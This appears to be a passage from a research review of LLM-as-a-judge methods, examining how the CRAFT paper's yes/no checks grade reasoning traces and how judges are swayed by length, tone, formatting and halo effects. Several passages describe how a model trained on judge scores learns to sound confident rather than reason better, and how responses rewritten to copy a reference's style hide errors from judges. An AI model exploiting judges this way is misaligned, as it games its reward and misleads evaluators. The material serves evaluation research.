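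The judge's prompt isn't available, so the best evidence of what the judge does is the printed audits, which suggest that it checks more claims than the loop requires. In one audit from an earlier version of the paper, the question was who won the Indy car race in a certain city. The untrained model listed documents 5, 12 and 14, then cited document 1 for the claim that Ryan Hunter-Reay had won. The loop would have skipped this claim because document 1 wasn't on the list, but the judge failed it on the grounds that document 1 didn't contain it. In an audit from the latest version, the grounding failure also concerns an unlisted document, document 8, when the trace had listed only 6 and 7.

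The judge also seems to catch some uncited claims. The earlier version includes the untrained model's reasoning about *MacGruder and Loud*, which cites one document for the statement that Lorraine Crosby is English and another for the American income. The false claim between them, that the creator is therefore English, has no citation, but the judge still failed the trace on grounding. This is better than the loop would have done, though a handful of audits can't show that the judge catches such claims reliably.

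The judge did less well on the trained model's trace for the same question. In the earlier version, this trace listed documents 8 and 4 but took the income figure from document 2. The judge recorded that the trace had cited only 8 and 4, and wrongly passed it on the citation check. On grounding, the judge recorded the income as verified, although it would have skipped that claim, which supplied the answer, if it had followed the loop literally.

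The verdict on the income claim also depends on what counts as support. The untrained model's trace describes the figure in document 2 as the mean income of an American household, but the trained model presented it as the average income of an American. A strict reader could reject the claim because a household can have several earners. A lenient reader could reasonably accept it, as the judge did, because the benchmark counts the figure as correct. The criterion in the pseudocode is whether the document supports the claim, with no further definition of "support".

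### True claims that don't help, and claims that are missing

A document can support a claim that has no bearing on the question. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods based on claim splitting, such as HalluMeasure and KnowHalu, are good at finding factual errors but may be worse at finding invalid logic. A model can make true statements that don't lead to its answer.

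FaithRL is a training method with a verifier that gives every step of the reasoning a 1 or a 0. A step gets a 1 if it uses only the evidence required to answer the question. Let *U* be the set of facts that a step uses, and *N* the smallest set of evidence that is enough to answer the question. Then

step score = 1 if *U* ⊆ *N*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the Orrin Bridge trace also included the claim that the bridge is painted red, and cited a document that supports it. The claim would pass CRAFT's grounding check, but FaithRL's verifier would give it a 0 because the bridge's color isn't needed to find out where its designer was born. If the verifier counts evidence sentence by sentence, even the true statement that Moe trained in Sweden would get a 0.

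Taken literally, the formula also accepts some bad steps. If the model misreads the right document, the step still passes because it uses only required evidence. A step that the model made up also passes, since it uses no evidence and the empty set is a subset of *N*. Gui and colleagues describe the verifier as testing whether the evidence strictly supports the step, so in practice it may be stricter than the formula.

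Their theory also assumes that a model relying only on the required evidence won't give a wrong answer, although it may say it doesn't know. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealization and report that it holds more than 80% of the time on standard benchmarks. That is good enough for a training signal, but a fair number of traces could still use the right evidence and reach a wrong answer.

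FaithRL avoids the choice between strict and proportional scoring because it doesn't combine the step scores into a score for the trace. During training, each step score changes only how strongly the model learns from that step. Unsupported steps get less of the credit when a trace does better than the others for the same question, and supported steps get less of the blame when it does worse. If the verifier wrongly rejects one step out of eight, the other seven keep their proper weight, so a 3% error rate for steps doesn't become a 22% error rate for traces. But anyone deciding whether to accept a particular trace still needs a way to combine the step scores.

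Gui and colleagues tested FaithRL on the three datasets that CRAFT uses. Compared with earlier methods that reward only the outcome, it lowered the rate of wrong answers by 4.7 percentage points on average and raised the rate of correct ones by 1.6 points. Declining to answer didn't count as wrong. The proportion of faithful steps rose by 31.1% on the kinds of question used in training and by 6.5% on other kinds. FaithRL also changes the reward for declining to answer, so these results can't show how much the verifier contributed.

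The verifier and CRAFT's score for the list of cited documents are hard to use outside a benchmark because both depend on knowing which evidence a question requires. CRAFT's grounding check and the share of supported claims need only the retrieved documents, which is why Langfuse recommends the share of supported claims for live traffic.

None of these checks penalizes a trace for leaving something out. If the reasoning about the Orrin Bridge stated only that Moe designed it, every claim would be supported and every step would use required evidence. DeCE, a method for grading long answers, accounts for omissions by checking an answer against criteria drawn from a reference answer. Its recall score is the share of the criteria that the answer meets, and its precision score is the share of the answer that is accurate and relevant. If the criteria were the designer's name and her country of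 birth, an answer that gave only the name would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

CRAFT has no reference answer for the reasoning, so it relies on the plan check to catch omissions. That check can't catch them when the plan itself is incomplete, as in the *Holiday Harmony* trace.

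## Why would yes/no questions limit a judge's bias?

Liu and colleagues give their judge yes/no checks "to limit bias propagation". A *judge bias* is a systematic error caused by a feature that shouldn't count, such as the length of a trace. *Bias propagation* is the spread of that error, either from one check to the others or from the judge to a model that learns from its scores.

### Features that sway a judge

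*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve biases and tests for them by changing something irrelevant and running the judge again. In one example, two assistants calculate the dot product of (−3, 5) and (−2, 1), and the judge has to pick the better answer. To test for *length bias*, another model pads the weaker answer without adding information. To test for *authority bias*, it adds a reference to a book that doesn't exist. If either change makes the judge pick the weaker answer, the judge is biased.

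*Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Suppose the first answer is that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and the second is that 3.8 is greater than 3.11. A judge with this bias might pick whichever answer comes second, and so contradict itself when the two are swapped.

CRAFT's judge reads one trace at a time, so it can't favor an answer because of its position. Biases toward length and authority are more of a concern. The claims in a trace come with document numbers, and a judge swayed by the presence of a citation could accept "Moe was born in Sweden (document 4)" without checking document 4.

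Ye and colleagues also describe *fallacy oversight*, in which a judge ignores a mistake in the reasoning because the result is correct. Their example is the argument that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. This bias would be especially damaging in an audit. A judge that had calculated the $59,039 itself could approve the untrained model's trace about *MacGruder and Loud*, which is the kind of trace the audit is meant to catch.

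The *halo effect* is broader. A general impression of the whole affects the judgement of each part, so a tidy plan might make a judge less strict about the claims. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in human ratings in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests language models for it by asking for a rating of one attribute of an asset, then asking again with a good or bad description of an unrelated attribute added. The model shows a halo effect if the good description raises the rating or the bad one lowers it.

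*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in twelve LLM judges that scored essays on several traits. Trait scores can correlate without a halo effect, because a good essay is often good in several ways. The study therefore measured correlations between residuals, the part of each score that a statistical model of the ratings doesn't explain. The mean correlation was 0.264, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

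When judges and trained human raters scored the same traits on two sets of essays, the median judge had a halo correlation of 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. No judge had a higher correlation than the more halo-prone human on either set. So LLM judges seem to have a halo effect, but replacing them with people wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

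### Explanations that fit the cue

The audits that Liu and colleagues print include a short reason for each result. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) give grounds to doubt that a reader could detect a bias from such reasons. They asked five openly available models with seven to nine billion parameters to compare two summaries of a document. In most of their experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same LLM, so neither deserved to win. They varied an irrelevant cue, such as a label that attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to an older summarizing program.

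In one test, the judges first chose between summaries with misleading labels and were then given the true labels. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, even though the text of the summaries stayed the same.

In another experiment, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text. Depending on the judge, 30% to 55% of the explanations then matched the cue, as when a judge praises padding as "detail". When they gave one summary a more confident tone, 48% to 67% did. Such explanations sound like proper reasons, so someone who read only the explanation would have trouble noticing that length or tone had influenced the judge.

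Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed substantially when the labels changed, even where the verdict stayed the same. They put the change at 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. By their formula, the two explanations would need a cosine similarity of about −0.5 or lower, which is implausible for texts about the same summaries. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure they also define. They give no confidence intervals, and the judges were small models. The experiments are good evidence that a judge's explanation can follow an irrelevant cue, but they don't show how often this would happen with a stronger judge.

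### Two routes for a bias to spread

Bias might propagate between criteria within one judgement. For example, if a judge favors a confident tone, the tone might help a trace pass the plan check, and the good impression might then help it pass the check on claims.

The bias can also spread to a model trained on the judge's scores. Confident traces earn higher rewards, so the model learns to sound confident, whether or not its reasoning improves. This can happen even if the judge scores only one criterion, when the bias can't spread between criteria. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they mean spread between criteria or to the trained model, and yes/no checks could prevent one without preventing the other.

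Some biases never reach the trained model. CRAFT's training method generates a group of traces for the same question and adjusts each trace's reward *R* to

adjusted reward = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the group's mean reward and *σ* its standard deviation. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to *σ* to avoid dividing by zero.) If the judge is too generous by the same amount to every trace, *μ* rises by that amount too, and the adjusted rewards don't change. A preference for confidence doesn't cancel in this way, because some traces in the group are more confident than others.

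### The argument for splitting the judgement

When a judge is asked whether a trace is good, the trace's tone, length and layout can all influence the answer. They have much less influence when the judge is asked whether the reasoning cites a document that isn't on the list. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) turn long grading prompts into lists of yes/no questions for this reason. They argue that a narrow question leaves little room for ambiguity.

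Some of CRAFT's checks are narrower than others, though. The yes/no format limits the judge's bias most in the citation check and less in the check on claims, where the judge has to decide what counts as support.

Yes/no questions also avoid the problem of interpreting grades. A score from 1 to 5 is only useful if the judge means the same thing by a 3 each time and the reader knows what that is. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) removed some of the grade descriptions from judges' instructions and found that their scores correlated best with human scores when only 1 and 5 were described. This suggests that describing the middle grades didn't help. But the judges could still use those grades, so the result doesn't show that two grades are enough.

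Another argument is that a mistake affects only one component. If the judge gets one of four checks wrong, the average is off by 0.25, whereas a mistake in a single yes/no verdict would change the score by 1.

In training, however, the smaller error can do just as much damage. If four traces deserve the same reward but the judge gives one an extra 0.25 for its tone, the adjustment above gives that trace a reward of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. An extra 1 would lead to exactly the same adjusted rewards, because *σ* would also be four times as large. The size of the mistake matters only when the traces also differ in other ways, such as when some have the wrong answer.

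The remaining argument is that averaging dampens random errors. Nguyen and Ghose call a list of questions an "error buffer" because a judge that misreads one question is unlikely to misread every related one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading criteria for language models, similarly argues that "independently verifiable criteria" make an evaluation harder to distort. Both arguments assume the judge's mistakes are at least partly independent.

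### How much averaging helps

A simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. Let the error on a check be the judge's result minus the correct result, so that a wrong pass is 1, a wrong failure is −1, and a correct result is 0. Suppose that each of *m* checks has an error with variance *v*, and that the errors on any two checks have correlation *r*. The sum of the errors has variance *mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv*. Dividing the sum by *m* divides its variance by *m*², so

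variance of the average error = *v*(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) / *m*.

If a judge wrongly passes 10% of broken links, the variance of its error on one such check is *v* = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Averaging four checks with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.0225, so the standard deviation, or typical spread of the errors, falls from 0.3 to 0.15. If the errors have a correlation of *r* = 0.8, the variance of the average is 0.0765 and the standard deviation is 0.28, hardly better than a single check.

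| Correlation between errors | Variance with 4 checks | Variance with 16 checks | Limit with any number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0056 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0394 | 0.0267 | 0.0225 |
| 0.8 | 0.0765 | 0.0731 | 0.0720 |
| 1 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |

The last column is *rv*, the part of the variance that extra checks cannot remove. At a correlation of 0.25, even an unlimited number of checks does no better than four independent ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* found an average correlation close to this for essay judges, but that is only a rough guide because essay traits differ from CRAFT's checks. Liu and colleagues don't report how their own judge's errors correlate.

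The variance also doesn't measure any tendency to err in one direction. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of broken links, traces in which every link is broken will score 0.1 on average instead of 0. Adding more checks doesn't reduce a bias that they all share, even if their errors are independent.

*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) had a judge grade each search result separately on exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit, then combined the grades. The combined scores were still higher than those of human annotators. This did little harm to the ranking of search systems, because the judge was about equally lenient with all of them. A bias toward long text would be worse, since it would favor the systems that returned longer passages.

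CRAFT also benefits less from the "error buffer" than a longer list of questions would. Nguyen and Ghose have in mind several questions about the same quality, such as a summary's coherence, but CRAFT has only one question for each link. If the judge gets the plan check wrong, the other three checks may keep the average from moving far, but none of them corrects the result for the plan.

### One call or several

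Whether the errors are independent depends partly on whether the judge receives the questions together or separately. An LLM writes its output piece by piece, and what it has already written becomes part of the input for the next piece. If the judge answers all four checks in one call, a "no" on the plan check is part of its input when it checks the citations. If each check has its own call, the input contains only the question, the documents and the trace.

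*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses a separate call for each criterion in its main results, following earlier recommendations for avoiding halo effects. It also has a second mode, in which the judge reads all the criteria at once but still returns a verdict on each. CRAFT may well use something like the second mode.

Separate calls can't make the errors fully independent, because the same model reads the same trace every time. A confident tone, or a document that the model tends to misread, can influence all four calls. If CRAFT's judge currently needs one call per trace, separate calls would also raise the total for a training run from about 160,000 to about 640,000.

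Overlap between the questions also correlates the judge's answers, even when each question is asked in a separate call. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) requires that no two criteria penalize the same error, because the overlap would inflate the penalty. For example, the judge counted the nationality in the *MacGruder and Loud* trace against it on three checks, so if the judge had been mistaken about the nationality, it would probably have got all three wrong. Telling the judge to ignore whether the claims are true when it judges the plan would reduce that risk.

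Tapwal and colleagues' experiments suggest that listing criteria in a prompt isn't enough to limit bias. One of their prompts told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing a summary. The judge was more easily swayed with this prompt than with the plain one. Padding a summary raised the probability of a verdict in its favor by 0.09 to 0.14, compared with 0.04 to 0.11 with the plain prompt. A confident tone had similar effects. The prompt as printed asks only for an overall verdict and an explanation, so the criteria may have given the judge more ways to justify its preference without making it answer separately on each one.

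Judges did much better with the same four criteria when they first wrote notes on each one, with quotations from the texts, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone. Padding or a confident tone then raised the probability by at most 0.02, partly because these judges usually declared a tie, which was the right verdict for two paraphrases. In an audit, the judge could similarly quote the sentence about Moe's birthplace from document 4 before deciding whether the claim has support. This could be at least as useful as splitting the questions, and an audit could do both.

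### What splitting gives up

A yes/no answer doesn't show how fully the reasoning meets a criterion. Reasoning that addresses three of a plan's four sub-questions fails the plan check, just like reasoning that ignores the plan completely. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of grading, recommends yes/no criteria when there is a defensible threshold and graded criteria when differences in degree are meaningful. By that standard, the citation check suits a yes/no answer better than the plan check does.

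Asking more yes/no questions could recover the degree that a single one loses. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes advice to split criteria at the word "and", so that naming George Washington as the first US president and mentioning his two terms become separate items. CRAFT could similarly ask one yes/no question for each sub-question in the plan and use the share of passes as the score. That share would depend partly on how many sub-questions the model wrote.

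Yes/no questions don't remove a judge's bias. A slight preference for confidently worded traces would change a borderline trace's score from 0 to 1 but wouldn't affect clear cases. On a five-point scale, the same preference might change many scores a little. Which effect is worse depends on how many traces are borderline.

The choice of questions can also introduce bias. CRAFT's plan check favors a model that plans very little, and even an unbiased judge could have passed the one-question plan in the *Holiday Harmony* trace.

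A written list of questions at least makes these faults visible and testable. *Rubricon* (2026) generates grading criteria automatically and measures how often sample responses pass each one. It gives priority to criteria that separate strong responses from weak ones, and removes those that weak or evasive responses can satisfy. A trial with deliberately lazy plans would have exposed the weakness in CRAFT's plan check.

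Separate results can also reveal a judge's bias. In one of the tests in *Autorubric*, the judge detected 70% of the cases of brevity but only 14% of the cases of verbosity. An overall score would have hidden this difference, although splitting the judgement didn't correct it.

The objection that applies most directly to CRAFT is that an overall verdict can bring back the judge's general impression. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked judges for their preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, as well as overall. Across the models compared, the style score correlated perfectly with the overall score, while conciseness correlated only weakly. This doesn't prove that style determined the overall preference, because a halo effect could also have raised the style scores of models that the judge liked for other reasons. Either way, asking about five criteria didn't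 make the overall preference a balanced summary of them.

CRAFT's published Faithfulness figures come from an overall verdict of this kind, so the argument about averaging applies to the training reward, not to those figures.

A program could replace the verdict with a fixed rule, such as answering yes only when all four checks pass. This would keep the general impression out of the final step, but, as with the strict rule for claims, independent errors would then do more harm than correlated ones. Publishing the four pass rates separately would avoid both problems, but readers would have to compare four numbers instead of one.

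The CRAFT paper does not compare its four checks with a judge that gives a single score. Liu and colleagues train models with and without the judge's reward, but that tests whether having a judge helps, and a single-score judge might have helped as much. To test the effect of splitting the judgment into separate checks, they would need to have the same judge model assess the same traces using both methods, compare each set of results with human annotations, and measure how much padding or a more confident tone changed them.

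## Does splitting the judgement work in practice?

Other researchers have run parts of that comparison, mostly on summaries and chat answers. When they report that yes/no questions work, they may mean any of three things:

- Different judges agree with one another.
- The judges agree with people.
- Irrelevant cues, such as padding or a confident tone, don't change the judges' answers.

Judges can agree with one another and with people while still following a cue such as a confident tone. Suppose that 80 of 100 traces are sound and 20 have a broken link, and that 10 of the broken traces have a confident tone. Two judges pass all the sound traces and the 10 confident broken ones, and fail the other 10. They agree with each other on all 100 traces and with a careful human reader on 90, and the 10 they get wrong are the broken traces with a confident tone.

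### Agreement between judges

The clearest success for yes/no questions is *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used lists of them in place of broad grading criteria and tested them with 12 judge models on several datasets. Average agreement between the judges rose by 0.45, a large gain given that agreement measures usually have a maximum of 1. The judges' scores also varied less.

Lee and colleagues think judges disagreed because of subjective criteria combined with graded scales. CheckEval changes both, giving the judge narrower questions and allowing only yes or no answers. The gain therefore doesn't show how much splitting the judgement contributed. Testing a judge that gives one yes or no for the whole text would help separate the two effects.

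Nguyen and Ghose ran a similar test with newer judges (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6). They used SummEval, a set of summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For each quality, each judge answered a list of yes/no questions five times. They then trained a small model built from decision trees on half of the summaries to predict the average human rating from the judges' answers.

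Nguyen and Ghose measured agreement by rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 and subtracting the average gap between two judges from 1. Agreement was 0.84 with ordinary prompts and 0.96 with the full method. On the original scale, the average gap fell from 0.64 points to 0.16.

The learned step may account for much of this gain, because it pulls every judge's result toward the same human ratings. If the yes/no answers contained no information, the statistical model would predict the same score for every summary, the average human rating, and the judges would agree perfectly. Nguyen and Ghose acknowledge that their measure doesn't correct for chance, and advise reading it together with accuracy.

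One of their tests is useful to anyone who may have to change judges. They trained the statistical model on the answers of three judges, then used it to score the answers of the fourth. Agreement stayed high whichever judge they left out.

Each judge also agreed closely with itself when it repeated the task. This agreement was already 0.97 with ordinary prompts and rose only to 0.98, so random variation between runs wasn't much of a problem to begin with.

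### Agreement with people

Lee and colleagues report that CheckEval's scores correlate strongly with human judgements. Strongly correlated scores rise and fall together, but they can still be far apart. If people give three summaries 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect. But if a summary needs a 4 to pass, people would pass two and the judge would pass none.

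Nguyen and Ghose measured how far the judge's scores were from human ratings. They compared a learned combination of the yes/no answers with CheckEval's simpler rule, which uses the share of "yes" answers as the score. For coherence, CheckEval's rule was less accurate than an ordinary prompt without a checklist. The learned combination was the most accurate method for all four qualities.

CRAFT's component average is also a simple share of "yes" answers. A learned combination could penalize a wrong answer more heavily than an incomplete document list. Four yes/no checks give only 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of answers, so a table of 16 scores would be enough. The 500 traces that CRAFT's annotators read could be a starting point for learning those scores, though some patterns would probably be too rare to give a reliable score.

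The learned combination also makes the score easier to explain, because a user can calculate how much each yes/no answer contributed without relying on the judge's account of its reasons. However, this explains only how the answers became a score. The statistical model doesn't receive the text, so it can't distinguish a correct "yes" from one the judge gave because the trace sounded confident.

*Ask, Don’t Judge* describes BinEval, a method in which an LLM writes detailed yes/no questions from a task description and answers each one independently. BinEval matched or outperformed strong earlier methods on the dialogue dataset Topical-Chat, on SummEval, and on QAGS, which tests whether summaries are factually consistent with their sources. Those earlier methods included UniEval and G-Eval, which prompts an LLM to reason and then fill in a form. BinEval's scores were also distributed more like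 human scores. Earlier judges often gave so many texts top marks that borderline texts were hard to tell from clearly flawed ones.

The especially strong QAGS results are the most relevant to CRAFT, because checking a summary against its source is much like checking whether claims are grounded. But a summary has no plan to follow and no final answer to justify, so these results provide little evidence about CRAFT's consistency checks.

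*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports a less favorable result. It tested checklists for choosing between two responses and for scoring a single response, and they didn't always improve the evaluation. Items with a negative effect often resembled items that people had written, so a question can seem reasonable without helping a judge predict what people will think of the whole text. The study suggests that flaws in the human evaluations may partly explain the result. It used only one English dataset for each task.

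*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) had people answer the same yes/no questions as the judge instead of giving overall scores. Its 38 annotators, who had experience in physics, chemistry, finance or consulting, wrote 80 tasks with roughly 15 to 60 criteria each. Three models each wrote a report for every task, and the annotators marked every report on every criterion, giving 7,347 answers. The judge received one report and one criterion at a time.

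The experts found the criteria clear. When two more annotators repeated 1,127 of the judgements, agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. The judges did less well. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers. If two raters say yes equally often,

macro-F1 = (1 + kappa) / 2,

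so the experts' agreement corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 96. Writing a criterion that people interpret in the same way doesn't guarantee that an LLM will apply it as they do.

All the judges in the comparison also scored lower on criteria about reasoning than on criteria about extracting information. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.4 on reasoning and 81.3 on extraction. Even the reasoning criteria may be easier than CRAFT's answer check. One reasoning criterion requires the report to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. A judge can look for that statement, whereas CRAFT's judge has to decide whether one statement follows from another.

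Wang and colleagues didn't compare their criteria with a single score for the whole report, so their results show how well judges answer separate yes/no questions, but not whether splitting the judgement helped.

### Resisting an irrelevant cue

*AutoChecklist* (2026), a tool that implements ten published methods for generating checklists, claims that yes/no answers avoid position bias. A grade from 1 to 5 also avoids it, as long as the judge reads one text at a time.

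The benefit of avoiding position bias may also be small with newer judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models that choose between two answers or declare a tie. It measured position bias by giving them identical answers and subtracting the share of choices for one position from the share for the other. The difference was at most 0.04, on a scale where 0 is an unbiased judge and 1 is a judge that always picks the same position.

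Formatting mattered far more. When two answers had the same content, one with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose, the preference for the formatted version was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

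One of Soumik's remedies was a rubric in which the judge scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5, then gave its choice separately. On 400 comparisons with known human preferences, the rubric changed agreement with people by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On 200 harder comparisons, in which the worse answer had some superficial appeal, the rubric made little difference to four judges but reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3-70B from 66.5% to 58.5%.

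Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the choice worked better. Soumik also combined this with the rubric and ran each comparison in both orders, declaring a tie if the two choices disagreed. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 show why agreement with people is a poor substitute for a test of bias:

| Method | Agreement with people | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|---|
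| Plain prompt | 58.0% | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.2% | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Reasoning, rubric and both orders | 69.5% | 0.73 | 0.14 |

The combined method agreed with people most often, but it also had the strongest preference for formatting, so high agreement did not rule out this bias. The plain prompt slightly favored shorter answers, while the combined method favored longer ones. The length figures come from only 50 pairs. The combined method also changes several things at once, so the rubric may not be responsible for the differences.

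Wang and colleagues tested a different cue, the identity of the model that wrote a report. The judge doesn't receive the model's name, but it might favor a familiar style. For each of the three models, they calculated

bias = average of (judge's answer − human answer),

with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their *bias index* is the largest of the three biases minus the smallest. GPT-4.1 passed more criteria than the experts did for every model, by 5.5, 4.6 and 5.0 percentage points. It was too lenient, but almost equally so with all three, and its index is 5.5 − 4.6 = 0.9. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano was too strict by 14.5 points with one model and by only 0.7 with another, for an index of 13.8. Both judges answered the same yes/no questions one at a time, so this format doesn't prevent favoritism by itself.

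More reasoning sometimes made favoritism worse. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 1.0 point too strict when judging reports by o3, another OpenAI model. At high effort, it was 1.6 points too lenient with them, and its bias index rose from 0.6 to 3.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge's preference for similar models may grow as it reasons for longer.

A judge with a low index can still be poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B had an index of only 1.7, but its macro-F1 was 41.5, lower than random guessing would probably achieve.

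A weak response can also be written to exploit a rubric. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a *criteria loophole bias*, in which a judge pays less attention to anything the rubric doesn't mention, and *criteria entanglement*, a halo effect between the criteria. To test how vulnerable rubrics make a judge, they took 1,056 pairs of responses in which the better one was known and had another model rewrite the worse one to exploit the rubric without changing the response's meaning.

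On the original pairs, adding a rubric changed the judges' accuracy by between −0.25 and +3.28 points. After the rewriting, the rubric lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 0.88 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 0.59, but 0.88 points is only about nine of the 1,056 pairs. The experiment is also weak evidence about carefully written yes/no checks, because the judges gave graded scores and an LLM wrote the rubrics. The loophole is a more general risk, and in CRAFT it could affect errors inside the reasoning field.

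### Do the criteria stay separate?

Splitting the judgement can limit the spread of a bias only if the judge distinguishes between the criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared each answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues converted these judgements to scores from 1 to 5.

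Most pairs of criteria had a correlation above 0.93. The criteria would correlate somewhat even without a halo effect, but five scores that correlate this strongly contain little more information than one.

Feuer and colleagues fitted formulas to predict each judge's overall verdict from its five criterion scores. The best formula left 26.2% of the variance in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it left around 90% unexplained with reasoning turned off and 70.8% with reasoning turned on. The verdicts therefore depended partly on something other than the scores the judges had just given, or were partly random.

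These judges gave all their scores in one pass. When Feuer and colleagues asked for the criteria one at a time, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed the same. They conclude that scoring all the criteria at once didn't cause the problems. But as with Shin's test of claim splitting, a stable ranking doesn't guarantee stable scores for single traces, and CRAFT's training depends on those scores.

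Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?*, reached a different result on summaries, dialogue and essays. They tested four judge models with three prompts on four datasets, and the scores for individual traits explained between 75.5% and 93.4% of the variance in the overall scores. The judges, tasks and scoring methods all differed from those of Feuer and colleagues, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different result.

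Trait scores can closely predict an overall score because of a halo effect, where the judge's general impression of a text influences its score for every trait. Bhat and Varma therefore damaged one trait of a text at a time. They found that an overall score could be easy to predict from the trait scores and still not respond as it should when a trait got worse.

They also compared how much weight judges and people gave to each trait. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, was between −0.07 and 0.20. Without ties, a tau of 0.20 means judges and people put 60% of the pairs of traits in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. CRAFT's judge could similarly base its overall verdict on its four checks and still give too much weight to an incomplete document list and too little to a wrong answer.

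The rubric's structure explained 38.4% of the variation in how judges combined traits, while the choice of model explained 2.2%. Changing the judge may therefore do little to correct the weighting, although it could still improve the individual answers. A formula would set the weights instead of the judge, whether it is fixed or learned from human ratings, as Nguyen and Ghose's is.

### Evidence from reasoning, and a test on traces

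The favorable results come mainly from yes/no questions, while much of the evidence on bias and overlapping criteria comes from graded scores:

| Study | What the judge gave | What it judged | Main results concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes/no answers | Generated text | Agreement between judges and with people |
| Nguyen and Ghose | Yes/no answers, then a learned score | Summaries | Agreement between judges and with people |
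| *Ask, Don’t Judge* | Yes/no answers | Summaries and dialogue | Agreement with people |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes/no answers, one at a time | Professional reports | Agreement with people, favoritism |
| Soumik | Grades from 1 to 5 and a choice | Chat answers | Agreement with people, resistance to cues |
| Li and colleagues | Mostly graded scores | Various texts, including mathematics | Resistance to rewritten responses |
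| Feuer and colleagues | Grades from 1 to 5 | Chat answers | Separation of criteria |
| Bhat and Varma | Trait scores and an overall score | Summaries, dialogue and essays | How judges combine traits |

The graded results bear less directly on CRAFT, because a bias that shifts many grades slightly may change yes/no answers only for borderline traces.

The mathematics experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to an audit of a reasoning trace. Judges had to locate the error in a solution to an Olympiad problem, with the official solution as a reference. Another model then rewrote the faulty solution to resemble the official one in style. The attack succeeded if a judge had located the error in the original but missed it in the rewritten version. Copying the reference's style succeeded more often in mathematics than in any other domain they tested. They link this to stock expressions such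 as "therefore" and "let x be", which judges seem to take as signs of quality.

This is direct evidence that presentation can hide a reasoning error from a judge. The success rate probably overstates the effect, because it counts only changes from right to wrong. A judge whose answers vary between runs would produce some of those changes even if nobody had rewritten the solution. The judges had a reference solution and no rubric for this task, so the experiment doesn't test whether narrower questions would have helped.

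None of these eight studies compares split and single judgements of the same reasoning traces. A suitable experiment could start with sound traces in CRAFT's format and make four faulty copies of each, with one broken link per copy. In the Orrin Bridge example, one copy would change the answer to "Sweden" and another would leave document 4 off the list. Each copy would also need a padded version and a confident version. Human annotators would confirm that every copy has the intended fault and no others.

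The same judge model would assess all of them in five ways:

- one yes/no verdict on the whole trace
- one grade from 1 to 5 on the whole trace
- four yes/no checks in one call
- four yes/no checks in separate calls
- four grades from 1 to 5 in separate calls

Comparing the single yes/no verdict with the yes/no checks would show the effect of splitting the judgement, and comparing the checks with the grades would show the effect of the yes/no format. CheckEval's gain in agreement mixes these two effects. Comparing one call for all the criteria with a separate call for each would show whether a judge's earlier answers influence its later ones. Researchers would need to decide in advance how the checks or grades combine to accept or reject the trace, so that the methods can be compared.

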